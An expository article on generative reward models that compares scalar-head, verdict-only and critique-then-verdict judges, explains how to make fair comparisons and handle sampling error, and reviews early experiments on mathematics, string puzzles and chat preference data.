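# Generative reward models: separating the effect of written reasoning from that of next-token scoring

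## What are the three kinds of reward model?

A reward model scores or ranks another model's answers. The other model is usually a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a fragment of a word) after another. The reward model is usually a language model too, adapted for scoring. Some reward models return only a number, some reply with a single word to a question about the answer's quality, and some write a critique before giving a verdict.

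### Uses of a reward model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model generates N answers to a question, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this to GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They trained a verifier, which is a reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct, then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and kept the one the verifier ranked first. A larger N helps only up to a point (about 400 solutions in their tests), because a larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well.

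Reward models also stand in for human raters, whose judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Developers have a model compare the answers of competing systems and rank the systems by the results. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) calls language models in this role "LLM-based judges" and notes that they can also supply rewards during training.

In training, the model that learns from the scores goes by the name of policy. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write the common objective as

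$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $r$ the reward model's score. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Errors in $r$ can do lasting damage here because training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

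### Preference pairs and the state after the last token

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which human labelers see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Each resulting example contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A strong language model can do the labeling instead. Solutions to math problems are easier to label. Cobbe and colleagues marked a solution correct if it reached the right final number, though this let through some solutions with flawed reasoning.

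All the designs start from the same internal quantity. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, computes a long vector of numbers at every token of its input, the hidden state. The hidden state at the last token depends on all the text before it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it as $h_{x,y}$ for a prompt $x$ followed by an answer $y$. In ordinary text generation, $h$ goes into the language-modeling head, a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $U$ by $h$ gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

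$$p(v\mid x,y)=\frac{\exp(U_v\cdot h_{x,y})}{\sum_{v'}\exp(U_{v'}\cdot h_{x,y})}.$$

Reward models differ in which output layer receives $h$, and in what text the network has processed by the time it computes $h$.

### Scalar-head models

A scalar-head model drops $U$ and puts a single vector $u$ in its place. The score is one dot product,

$$r(x,y)=u\cdot h_{x,y}.$$

The network processes the prompt and the answer once, writes nothing, and returns a number. This is the default design in open-source tools.

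Training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preference, from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the loss from it in a few steps. Suppose each answer $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i>0$, and a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i=e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. Maximizing the likelihood of the labelers' choices means minimizing, over all pairs,

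$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

with $y^{+}$ the chosen and $y^{-}$ the rejected answer. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Swap the two scores and the loss rises to 1.70. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero.

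If each solution is labeled correct or incorrect, developers can use binary cross-entropy instead. The sigmoid maps the raw output to a score $r$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $-\log r$ for a correct solution and $-\log(1-r)$ for an incorrect one. The score is then meaningful on its own, as an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

An example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) suits all the designs. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% cheaper together. How much does he save? The bundle costs 80% of 20 dollars, or 16, so Tim now pays 26 dollars and saves 34. The solution to be scored gives 42, because it misreads "each" and takes the 20% off 10 dollars instead of 20, which makes the bundle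 8 dollars.

Zhang and colleagues gave this wrong solution to a scalar verifier trained with binary cross-entropy. It returned a 0.999 probability that the solution was correct. The score comes with no explanation, so a user cannot tell whether the verifier missed the discount error or never represented the prices.

Cobbe and colleagues built their scalar head by rescaling the logit of one reserved vocabulary token, and Zhang and colleagues take the logit of a special token and pass it through a sigmoid. A scalar head built this way closely resembles a verdict token.

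### Verdict-only judges

A verdict-only judge keeps the language-modeling head. The developer appends a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the problem and solution, and takes the probability of the next token being Yes as the score:

$$r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I),$$

where $I$ is the appended question. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with Yes as the target after correct solutions and No after incorrect ones.

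For Tim's problem, the judge processes the problem, the faulty solution and the question in one pass, and the head assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. If Yes gets a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.7. Using this probability instead of the printed word preserves the judge's degree of confidence, and it lets best-of-N selection rank solutions that would all have received a Yes. The judge writes no intermediate steps, so it still has to catch the missing "each" in a single pass, as a scalar-head model does.

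### Critique-then-verdict judges

A critique-then-verdict judge generates text before it scores. It first samples a critique $c$ from its own next-token probabilities, and then the developer reads off the probability of Yes with the critique included in the input:

$$c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y,I_c),\qquad r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I_c,c,I).$$

The instruction $I_c$ is the prompt for the critique, and Zhang and colleagues use "Let's verify step by step." On Tim's problem, their judge checked the solution line by line and marked the 8-dollar bundle in the third step as incorrect. It calculated 20 dollars for the two services and 16 after the discount, then ended with No. The correct price was already in the input as text when the network computed the final hidden state.

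Sampling makes critiques vary, and a single critique can contain a mistake of its own. Zhang and colleagues therefore draw $K$ critiques and average the scores:

$$r_K(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,I_c,c_i,I).$$

They call this majority voting, although the formula averages probabilities instead of counting votes. By default, they use $K=32$ critiques. The averaged score for Tim's problem was 0.0015. With 32 critiques, the Yes probabilities add up to about 0.05, so no critique left more than a 5% chance of Yes.

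Such agreement is not guaranteed. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, drawn from a harder set of competition problems, a solution contains an error in simplifying the equation of a line. The judge's averaged score was 0.438, just below one half, so the critiques must have conflicted or ended in doubt. The scalar verifier gave the same solution 0.827. Zhang and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such cases occur.

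Averaging over repeated runs is useful only when the model samples a critique. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* that a scalar model returns the same reward for the same input each time, so running it again adds no information. The same is true of the probability that a verdict-only judge gives to Yes.

A developer can create a critique-then-verdict judge by prompting an existing model to judge, with no further training. This practice is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Zhang and colleagues instead trained their grade-school mathematics judge on critiques that another language model had written with access to a correct reference solution, and kept only critiques that ended in the right verdict.

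### One answer at a time, or two

The formulas above are all pointwise, meaning they score one answer without reference to any other. This includes scalar-head models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which need pairs of answers during training but score each answer separately in use.

A pairwise judge has both answers in its input and names the better one. Mahan and colleagues built their judges this way. The verdict-only version takes the next-token probabilities of two labels, such as A and B, one for each answer. The version with a critique samples its reasoning about both answers first and then produces a label. A pairwise verdict can still serve as a reward in training. If $p$ is the probability that a new answer beats a fixed reference answer, then under the Bradley-Terry model

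$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the right-hand side can take the place of the score.

A pairwise judge has difficulty rating a single answer, usually needs an extra procedure to handle more than two, and can change its verdict when the two answers swap places. Liu and colleagues avoid the first two problems by having their judge write one critique covering however many answers it receives and give each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. To combine several critiques, they add up each answer's scores.

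### A critique followed by a scalar head

Nothing forces a written critique to end in a verdict token. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, keep the language-modeling head and add a scalar head beside it. The first head produces the critique. The network then processes prompt, answer and critique together, and the second head turns the resulting hidden state into a number:

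$$c\sim p(\cdot\mid x,y),\qquad r(x,y)=u\cdot h_{x,y,c}.$$

For Tim's problem, such a model could write the same correction to the bundle price and then return a score such as −2.3 instead of a Yes or No. Averaging works here too. The model samples several critiques, scores the answer once after each, and takes the mean.

Ankner and colleagues first train the model to imitate critiques by a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. They then have the trained model write new critiques of the same answers, and fit the scalar head on these with the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the head learns from the kind of critique it will receive in use. A second loss term on the critique text preserves the model's ability to write critiques. *MM-RLHF* (2025) applies a similar two-headed design to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Liu and colleagues call the design "semi-scalar".

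With this combination added, the designs fill a two-by-two table:

| | Scalar head | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | Scalar-head model: $u\cdot h_{x,y}$ | Verdict-only judge: $p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)$ |
| **Critique first** | Critique-then-scalar model: $u\cdot h_{x,y,c}$ | Critique-then-verdict judge: $p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,c)$ |

### How researchers compare them

The usual measure of a reward model is static accuracy, the share of a fixed set of labeled examples that it judges correctly. A pointwise model judges a preference pair correctly when it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct.

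Three benchmarks come up repeatedly. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and covers ordinary chat, chat with trick questions or subtly wrong answers, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model notices small errors and disregards style. The answers in one of its pairs differ only in whether Schrödinger's cat illustrates "superposition" or "entanglement", and the hardest comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a longer or better formatted wrong one. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong.

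JudgeBench presents every pair to a judge in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as errors. This rule is harder on pairwise judges than on pointwise ones. A pairwise judge that guessed at random each time would pass a quarter of the pairs, whereas a pointwise judge that gave each answer a random score would pass half, because the scores stay the same when the answers are swapped.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that uses newly collected human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) object to static accuracy more broadly, arguing that a model can do well on clean test text and still falter when a user's prompt contains typos or irrelevant details.

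On benchmarks like these, the critique-then-verdict judge often outperforms the scalar-head model, as it did on Tim's problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training "with next-token prediction on synthetic chain-of-thought rationales", or machine-written critiques. But their judge differed from the scalar verifier in several ways. It scored through the language-modeling head, and it wrote out the corrected price before giving a verdict. It had also learned from critiques written with access to a correct solution, and it used the computation of 32 critiques, compared with one pass for the scalar verifier. This comparison runs diagonally across the table, from the top left cell to the bottom right, so it can't establish which difference is responsible when the critique-then-verdict judge wins.

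## What must a fair comparison hold fixed?

Training every judge on the same preference pairs is not enough to make a comparison fair. The judges can still differ in how much they learn about each example, what text they receive at test time and how much computation they use to reach a verdict. Any of these differences can shift accuracy by as much as whether a judge outputs a number or writes a critique.

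### What changes along with the format

The models being compared often differ in whether their input contains one answer or two. Mahan and colleagues, for instance, compared pairwise judges with pointwise Bradley-Terry models. A model given both answers can use the differences between them, which may help whether or not it writes anything. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, tested two models built on the same frozen image network on predicting which of two vehicle images was better. The pointwise model was right 91% of the time and the pairwise model 95%.

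The rule for counting contradictory verdicts also matters. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which covers reward models for images, points out that if accuracy is averaged over both presentation orders, every pair with contradictory verdicts scores 50%. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70% of pairs, contradicts itself on 20% and is wrong in both orders on 10%. Its accuracy is 80% by averaging and 70% if both verdicts must be right. Under the stricter rule, the pointwise version of the judge in *J1* (2025) beat the pairwise version.

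Swapping the order of the answers can change many of a judge's verdicts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options in a single pass and write no text, much like verdict-only judges. On JudgeBench, the swap changed 38.6% of verdicts from the smallest model, Kev-4B, and 7.7% to 12.9% from the strongest models.

The training loss tends to change with the output layer. Next-token prediction, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, covers the whole target text. If the target is a 200-token critique and a one-token verdict, the verdict supplies one of the 201 terms in the loss, and the other 200 train the model to write critiques. The best training settings also differ. Zhang and colleagues settled on a learning rate about twenty times higher for their generative verifiers than for their scalar one. A shared rate would have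 put one design at a disadvantage, so a fair comparison tunes each design separately, with equal effort.

Critiques can also carry information that the labels lack. If half the solutions in a training set are correct, each label carries one bit. A critique of Tim's cable problem adds that the error is in the third step and that the bundle costs 16 dollars. The teacher model of Zhang and colleagues had access to correct solutions, so its critiques could include such details, which the scalar verifier did not receive.

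Giving a judge a correct answer can make it much more accurate. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, put a reference answer from a stronger model into the prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose from 77.1% to 85.7%. In Subramanian's tests, a reference answer raised Kev-4B's score on JudgeBench from 66.6% to 88.0%, although the question also changed, from which response was better to whether a response agreed with the reference. Both judges had the reference while judging. A judge whose teacher once saw a reference gets weaker help, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

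Zhang and colleagues also trained their generative verifiers, but not their scalar one, to solve problems. A model that is better at solving a problem may be better at spotting errors in solutions to it, regardless of how it outputs its score.

A fair comparison must also hold the number of critiques fixed. Averaging 32 critiques multiplies the computation, and even one can be slow. On a laptop, Subramanian measured a median of 117 seconds per judgment for a 4-billion-parameter model that reasoned and 0.70 seconds for Kev-4B, which is the same size. A comparison should therefore report the result for a single critique before any result with votes.

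The base model and the prompt may be the most important things to hold fixed. Subramanian tested 14 models on identical JudgeBench questions, and their scores ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a detailed rubric for safety questions, its accuracy on them rose from 84.2% to 95.3%. Turning on its reasoning mode with the plain prompt raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

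The simplest control is to keep the same model and prompt and switch reasoning on or off. Jayarao and colleagues did this with Qwen3, and Subramanian did it with Qwen3.5-4B, whose JudgeBench accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.0% with reasoning on. Even then, small differences remain, since Subramanian ran the version with reasoning in one presentation order but averaged the version without it over both. We also can't learn anything about scalar heads this way, because the model gives its verdict in words whether reasoning is on or off.

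### A worked example

To separate the head from the critique, a developer has to fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table. Take these invented accuracies, for judges that share a base model, labels and input format:

| | Scalar head | Verdict token |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | 74% | 75% |
| **One critique** | 78% | 80% |
| **32 critiques, averaged** | not tested | 82% |

Reading across the rows gives the effect of the head. Moving from a scalar head to a verdict token adds 1 point without a critique (75 − 74) and 2 points with one (80 − 78). Reading down the columns gives the effect of the critique, which is 4 points with a scalar head (78 − 74) and 5 with a verdict token (80 − 75). The two effects are not independent, and their interaction is the same whichever way one calculates it:

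$$(80-78)-(75-74)=(80-75)-(78-74)=1.$$

Votes add another 2 points (82 − 80). The full gap is then

$$82-74=\underbrace{1}_{\text{head}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{critique}}+\underbrace{1}_{\text{interaction}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{votes}}=8.$$

The 1-point interaction comes from neither change alone. If the head is changed first, it gets credit for 1 point and the critique for 5. If the critique is added first, it gets credit for 4 points and the head for 2. Both attributions are correct, which is a good reason to publish all four accuracies and not just the effects.

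If the developer had tested only the scalar-head model and the judge with 32 votes, the result would have been 74% against 82%, which other causes could explain equally well. For example, if the verdict-only judge had scored 79% and the critique-then-scalar model 75%, the head would be worth 5 points, the critique 1, and the interaction nothing. A verdict-only judge would then deliver 5 of the 8 points in a single pass, and most of the money spent on critiques would be wasted. With the first set of numbers, the developer should pay for the critiques.

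There is no result for the critique-then-scalar model with 32 critiques, so we can't tell whether the 2-point gain from voting depends on the head. The other confounds also remain. If the judges in the lower rows learned from a teacher that had seen correct solutions, the "critique effect" includes any gain from that information.

### Requested and forced direct answers

The top row of the table assumes that a judge without a critique writes no reasoning. A scalar head guarantees this, and so does taking the probability of Yes directly after the question. But many developers ask a chat model for only a verdict and let it generate a reply, which may contain reasoning anyway.

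Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters in question answering. They tested 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500), and logic and language tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), under three conditions. For chain-of-thought, they prompted the models to reason step by step before answering. For a requested answer, they prompted the models to give only the final answer, with no working. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

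On each of the mathematics sets, 43% of requested answers ran past those 16 tokens, as did 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. Even when the prompt forbade any working under any circumstances, the models answered at length a third of the time. Some of that text was padding, but a language model that read a sample of the answers found a real step toward the solution in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, compared with at most 1% of the short ones.

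The effect on the measured value of reasoning can be large. Ariel and colleagues also ran a commercial model, Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off. On 398 problems from MATH-500, chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. A little algebra explains most of the gap. Let $C$ be the accuracy with chain-of-thought, $F$ the accuracy of forced answers, and $w$ the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the gain over requested answers is

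$$C-\big[wC+(1-w)F\big]=(1-w)(C-F).$$

Qwen4-Max answered 79% of the requests at length, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. On GSM8K, $w$ ranged from 0% to 100% across the 29 models, so the error doesn't cancel when models are compared. In about one in five pairs of models, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more from reasoning.

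Forcing a model to answer immediately can itself lower accuracy. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with reasoning switched off. When their replies were prefilled with "The answer is" and an open answer box, accuracy on yes/no questions fell to 74.7%, from 83.9% without the prefill. The loss of written reasoning can't explain this drop, because a plain instruction to answer directly almost eliminated visible reasoning on these questions and accuracy stayed at 83.9%. A comparison can therefore exaggerate the value of reasoning if its baseline forces an answer, or hide that value if its baseline only requests a direct one.

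Both studies are about answering questions, not judging answers. With reasoning mode off and no further instruction, Lei and colleagues found visible reasoning in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% to multiple-choice questions and nearly all to open-ended ones. This suggests that the problem is smaller for judges, which choose between Yes and No or between A and B. However, Lei and colleagues also rewrote numerical problems so that the prompt proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, which is the task of a pointwise judge. One model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned visibly in 37% of its replies to these prompts. A written check is also likely to help most in mathematics.

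In the worked example, if the verdict-only judge reasoned on 40% of the pairs and did as well on them as the judge with a critique, it would score 77% instead of 75%. The measured effect of the critique would then shrink from 5 points to 3.

In several comparisons of judges, the non-reasoning baseline still writes more than a verdict. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning mode, but the prompt for the non-reasoning mode asked for a short explanation before the verdict. Its results therefore compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none. Jayarao and colleagues estimated that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning mode off, used 18% to 30% as much computation to write its reply as to process the prompt. Writing a token takes roughly as much computation as processing one, and the prompt contained a question and two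 full answers, so the replies must have been much longer than a bare verdict.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which the prompt told judges to give their decision with no rationale. On the harder questions, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Strong judges may not need to write out their reasoning, or they may have written some despite the instruction. Reply length would help distinguish these explanations, so any study that relies on asking judges for only a verdict should report it.

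### Sampling error

A well-controlled comparison can still mislead if the test set is small. If a judge's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At an accuracy near 75%, the standard error is 2.3 points on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench and 0.9 points on a set of 2,480. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a score of 75% on JudgeBench is compatible with a true accuracy from about 70% to 80%. Presenting each pair in both orders doesn't produce 700 independent pairs, because the two verdicts concern the same answers.

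The difference between two accuracies is noisier still. If two judges took separate tests of 350 pairs each, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 3.3 points. The interaction in the worked example combines four accuracies, so its standard error would be about 4.6 points, far more than the 1-point effect. Reducing the standard error of the gap between two judges to half a point would take about 15,000 pairs per judge.

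Testing both judges on the same items is much more precise. Some pairs are easy for every judge and some are hard for every judge, and these drop out of the comparison. Only the items on which one judge is right and the other wrong affect the gap. If the first judge alone is right on a share $b$ of the items and the second alone on a share $c$, the gap is $b-c$ and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

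In the example of the invented judges that score 80% and 75%, $b$ could be 8% and $c$ 3%. If both judge the same 350 pairs, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, so the 5-point gap is nearly three standard errors. With a separate set of 350 pairs for each judge, the standard error would be 3.2 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Jayarao and colleagues published such a breakdown for Qwen3-4B. In RewardBench's reasoning category, the reasoning mode alone was right on 16.6% of items and the non-reasoning mode alone on 1.7%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. In ordinary chat, the shares were 2.7% and 1.8%. In a set of 350 items, that would be about nine against six, and fifteen coin tosses often split at least that unevenly.

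Even paired tests may not detect differences of several points on small benchmarks. Subramanian used paired tests and found that gaps of up to 6.6 points between decision models and GPT-5.6 without reasoning were not statistically significant. "Statistically indistinguishable" in such a study does not mean equally accurate. These standard errors also reflect only the choice of test items. Retraining the same judge with a different random seed can change its accuracy too, and a developer can only measure that by repeating the training.

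## What did the first experiments with all three kinds find?

In 2024, two groups each trained all three kinds of reward model from the same base models and labels. Zhang and colleagues worked on string puzzles and school mathematics, and Mahan and colleagues on chat answers and solutions to reasoning problems. In both studies, the verdict-only judge did about as well as the scalar-head model on data like its training data. The best critique-then-verdict judges did better in most of the harder comparisons, but their main scores combine votes from 32 critiques, and in one case the voting accounts for the whole lead. The judges had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so their exact scores are now useful mainly as history.

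### String puzzles and school mathematics

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma, Google's family of open models, and measured each verifier by best-of-N selection, the share of problems for which its top-ranked solution was correct. One string puzzle asks a model to join the last letters of some words, so that "Noah Paul Elisha Rebecca" becomes "hlaa". The other asks it to sort words alphabetically. They trained the verifiers on lists of two to four words, then had them judge solutions for longer lists, of six words for the last-letter puzzle and five for sorting. For mathematics, they used GSM8K, with solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a larger Google model. They trained the verifiers on about 7,200 problems, with up to 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions each, then had them rank 16 solutions to each test problem.

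Without critiques, taking the score from a scalar output or from a Yes token made little difference. The verdict-only verifier matched the scalar one on some tasks and did slightly better on others. Poor tuning of the scalar verifier probably doesn't explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues searched over six learning rates, three strengths of weight decay and four dropout rates (weight decay and dropout both limit overfitting), and kept the version that did best on validation problems.

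Extra training is a more likely explanation, since only the generative verifiers also learned to write correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues removed this difference by training a verdict-only verifier on Yes and No labels alone. It still beat the scalar verifier on GSM8K at every amount of training data they tried. Training it to write solutions as well widened the lead. On GSM8K, the verifier did best when the loss for writing solutions had one quarter the weight of the loss for judging them, and much larger weights made it worse.

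In this experiment, the verdict token had a small advantage that didn't depend on practice in solving problems. Chance could account for some of it. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so if a verifier picks a correct solution for 90% of them, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with more training data doesn't rule this out, because the test problems stay the same.

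Critiques brought most of the improvement. On the string puzzles, the critique-then-verdict verifier came close to a perfect verifier, which would find a correct solution whenever the pool contained one. But its training critiques were unusually good, because a computer program wrote them without mistakes. For example, given the words "cell", "apple" and "courage" and the proposed order "apple, courage, cell", the critique first checks that the answer contains the same words as the question. It then spells out each neighboring pair letter by letter and checks whether the two words are in order. The critique ends in No because "courage" should come after "cell".

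Spelling the words out helps because a language model processes text in tokens that usually span several letters. Training on the critiques also taught the verifier a complete checking procedure for lists of any length, whereas the verdict-only verifier had to learn one from Yes and No labels. The string puzzles are therefore close to a best case for written reasoning. Few real judging tasks have an error-free procedure that a program can write down.

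GSM8K is more typical, because its training critiques came from a language model and contained some errors. A single solution by Gemini 1.0 Pro was correct for 73% of the test problems. When the 9-billion-parameter critique-then-verdict verifier chose among 16 solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for about 93%, a higher share than with any other method.

Part of that result came from giving the teacher correct solutions when it wrote the training critiques. When Zhang and colleagues left these solutions out, the 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 87.8% instead of 91.7%. Anyone who compares the 91.7% directly with the other verifiers' scores attributes these 3.9 points to written reasoning instead.

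A more capable teacher alone can't explain the result, though. The teacher was Gemini 1.0 Pro, the same model that had written the solutions. When Zhang and colleagues prompted it to judge solutions directly, with 32 critiques and no reference solution, it did substantially worse than the smaller Gemma verifiers they had trained.

The critique-then-verdict verifier could also learn more from each labeled solution, because a teacher can write several critiques of a solution that has only one correct label. The experiments on model size used four critiques per solution. Training on more critiques per solution improved the verifier more than training on more solutions per problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in individual critiques average out when the verifier sees several.

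### What one critique achieves

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how a critique can lead to the right verdict without locating the mistake. The problem says that Digimon came out 20 years ago, when John was twice as old as Jim, and asks how old Jim is now if John is 28. The proposed solution gives 44. The verifier approved a faulty equation in its line-by-line check, but it marked the final answer as incorrect and then solved the problem again. John was 8 when Digimon came out, so Jim was 4 and is now 24. The solution's averaged score was 0.0000. The verifier had learned this habit from its training critiques, whose teacher had compared each solution with an expected answer. Some of the benefit of a critique may therefore come from solving the problem a second time, which a judge can't do in writing if it gives only a verdict.

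In another example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution divides 90 by 7.5 and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. The right answer is 20%, because 90 minutes is 1.5 hours. The scalar verifier gave this solution 0.84. With critiques, the score was 0.25, the average Yes probability across 32 critiques. If every critique ended in a firm verdict, about 8 of the 32 accepted the wrong solution, so a verifier that wrote only one critique would have failed about one time in four.

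Zhang and colleagues compared votes with a single critique produced by greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. On GSM8K, averaging four sampled critiques was enough to beat the greedy one at all three model sizes (2, 7 and 9 billion parameters), and more capable models gained more from further votes. The critique-then-verdict verifier's lead at 32 votes therefore overstates what it achieves with one critique. A single critique still beat the scalar verifier on college mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

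The MMLU questions also tested whether the verifiers could handle material beyond the grade-school problems they had trained on. On abstract algebra, 50% of the answers selected by the scalar verifier were correct, compared with 53.5% of those selected with critiques. On elementary mathematics, the figures were 90.6% and 91.1%. In slides for their conference talk, Zhang and colleagues emphasized that the gains were larger on harder tasks, and hypothesized that language models "need tokens to think, even for verification". The results on these two subjects fit the pattern but are weak evidence for it. MMLU's abstract algebra test has only 100 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 5 points. The elementary mathematics test has 378, so a gap of half a point is about two answers.

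### Judges that learned from their own critiques

Mahan and colleagues used no teacher in their main experiment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, separately on two datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and UltraInteract contains multi-step solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. They tested each judge on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on RewardBench, whose prompts and answers come from other sources.

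The method for teaching critiques adapts STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a technique from 2022. The model writes a critique and a verdict for each pair in a third of the dataset, and the labels serve only to sort the critiques by whether their verdicts are right. The model trains on these critiques, then repeats the process with the next third, for three rounds in total.

Mahan and colleagues tried two ways of training on the sorted critiques. The simpler one imitates critiques that end in the right verdict and discards the rest. The other also uses the failures, through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let $q$ be the prompt with both answers, $c^{+}$ and $v^{+}$ a critique and verdict that turned out right, and $c^{-}$ and $v^{-}$ a critique and verdict that turned out wrong. The loss is

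$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(c^{+},v^{+}\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^{+},v^{+}\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(c^{-},v^{-}\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^{-},v^{-}\mid q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the judge being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a different score, which is now $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the probability $\pi$ gives a critique and its verdict to the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives them. Training raises the probability of successful critiques relative to failed ones.

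Critiques helped most before any training. When the original Llama model gave only a verdict, it was right on 52.3% of the UltraFeedback pairs, hardly better than guessing. With 32 critiques, it reached 67.8%. On RewardBench, critiques raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 75.2% (Mahan and colleagues give the second figure as 77.8% elsewhere in the paper).

Training on UltraFeedback closed most of this gap. The table gives the results for both datasets, with the DPO version as the critique-then-verdict judge.

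| | Trained on UltraFeedback: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraFeedback: RewardBench | Trained on UltraInteract: held-out pairs | Trained on UltraInteract: RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scalar-head model** | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| **Verdict-only judge** | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| **Critique-then-verdict judge, 32 votes** | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

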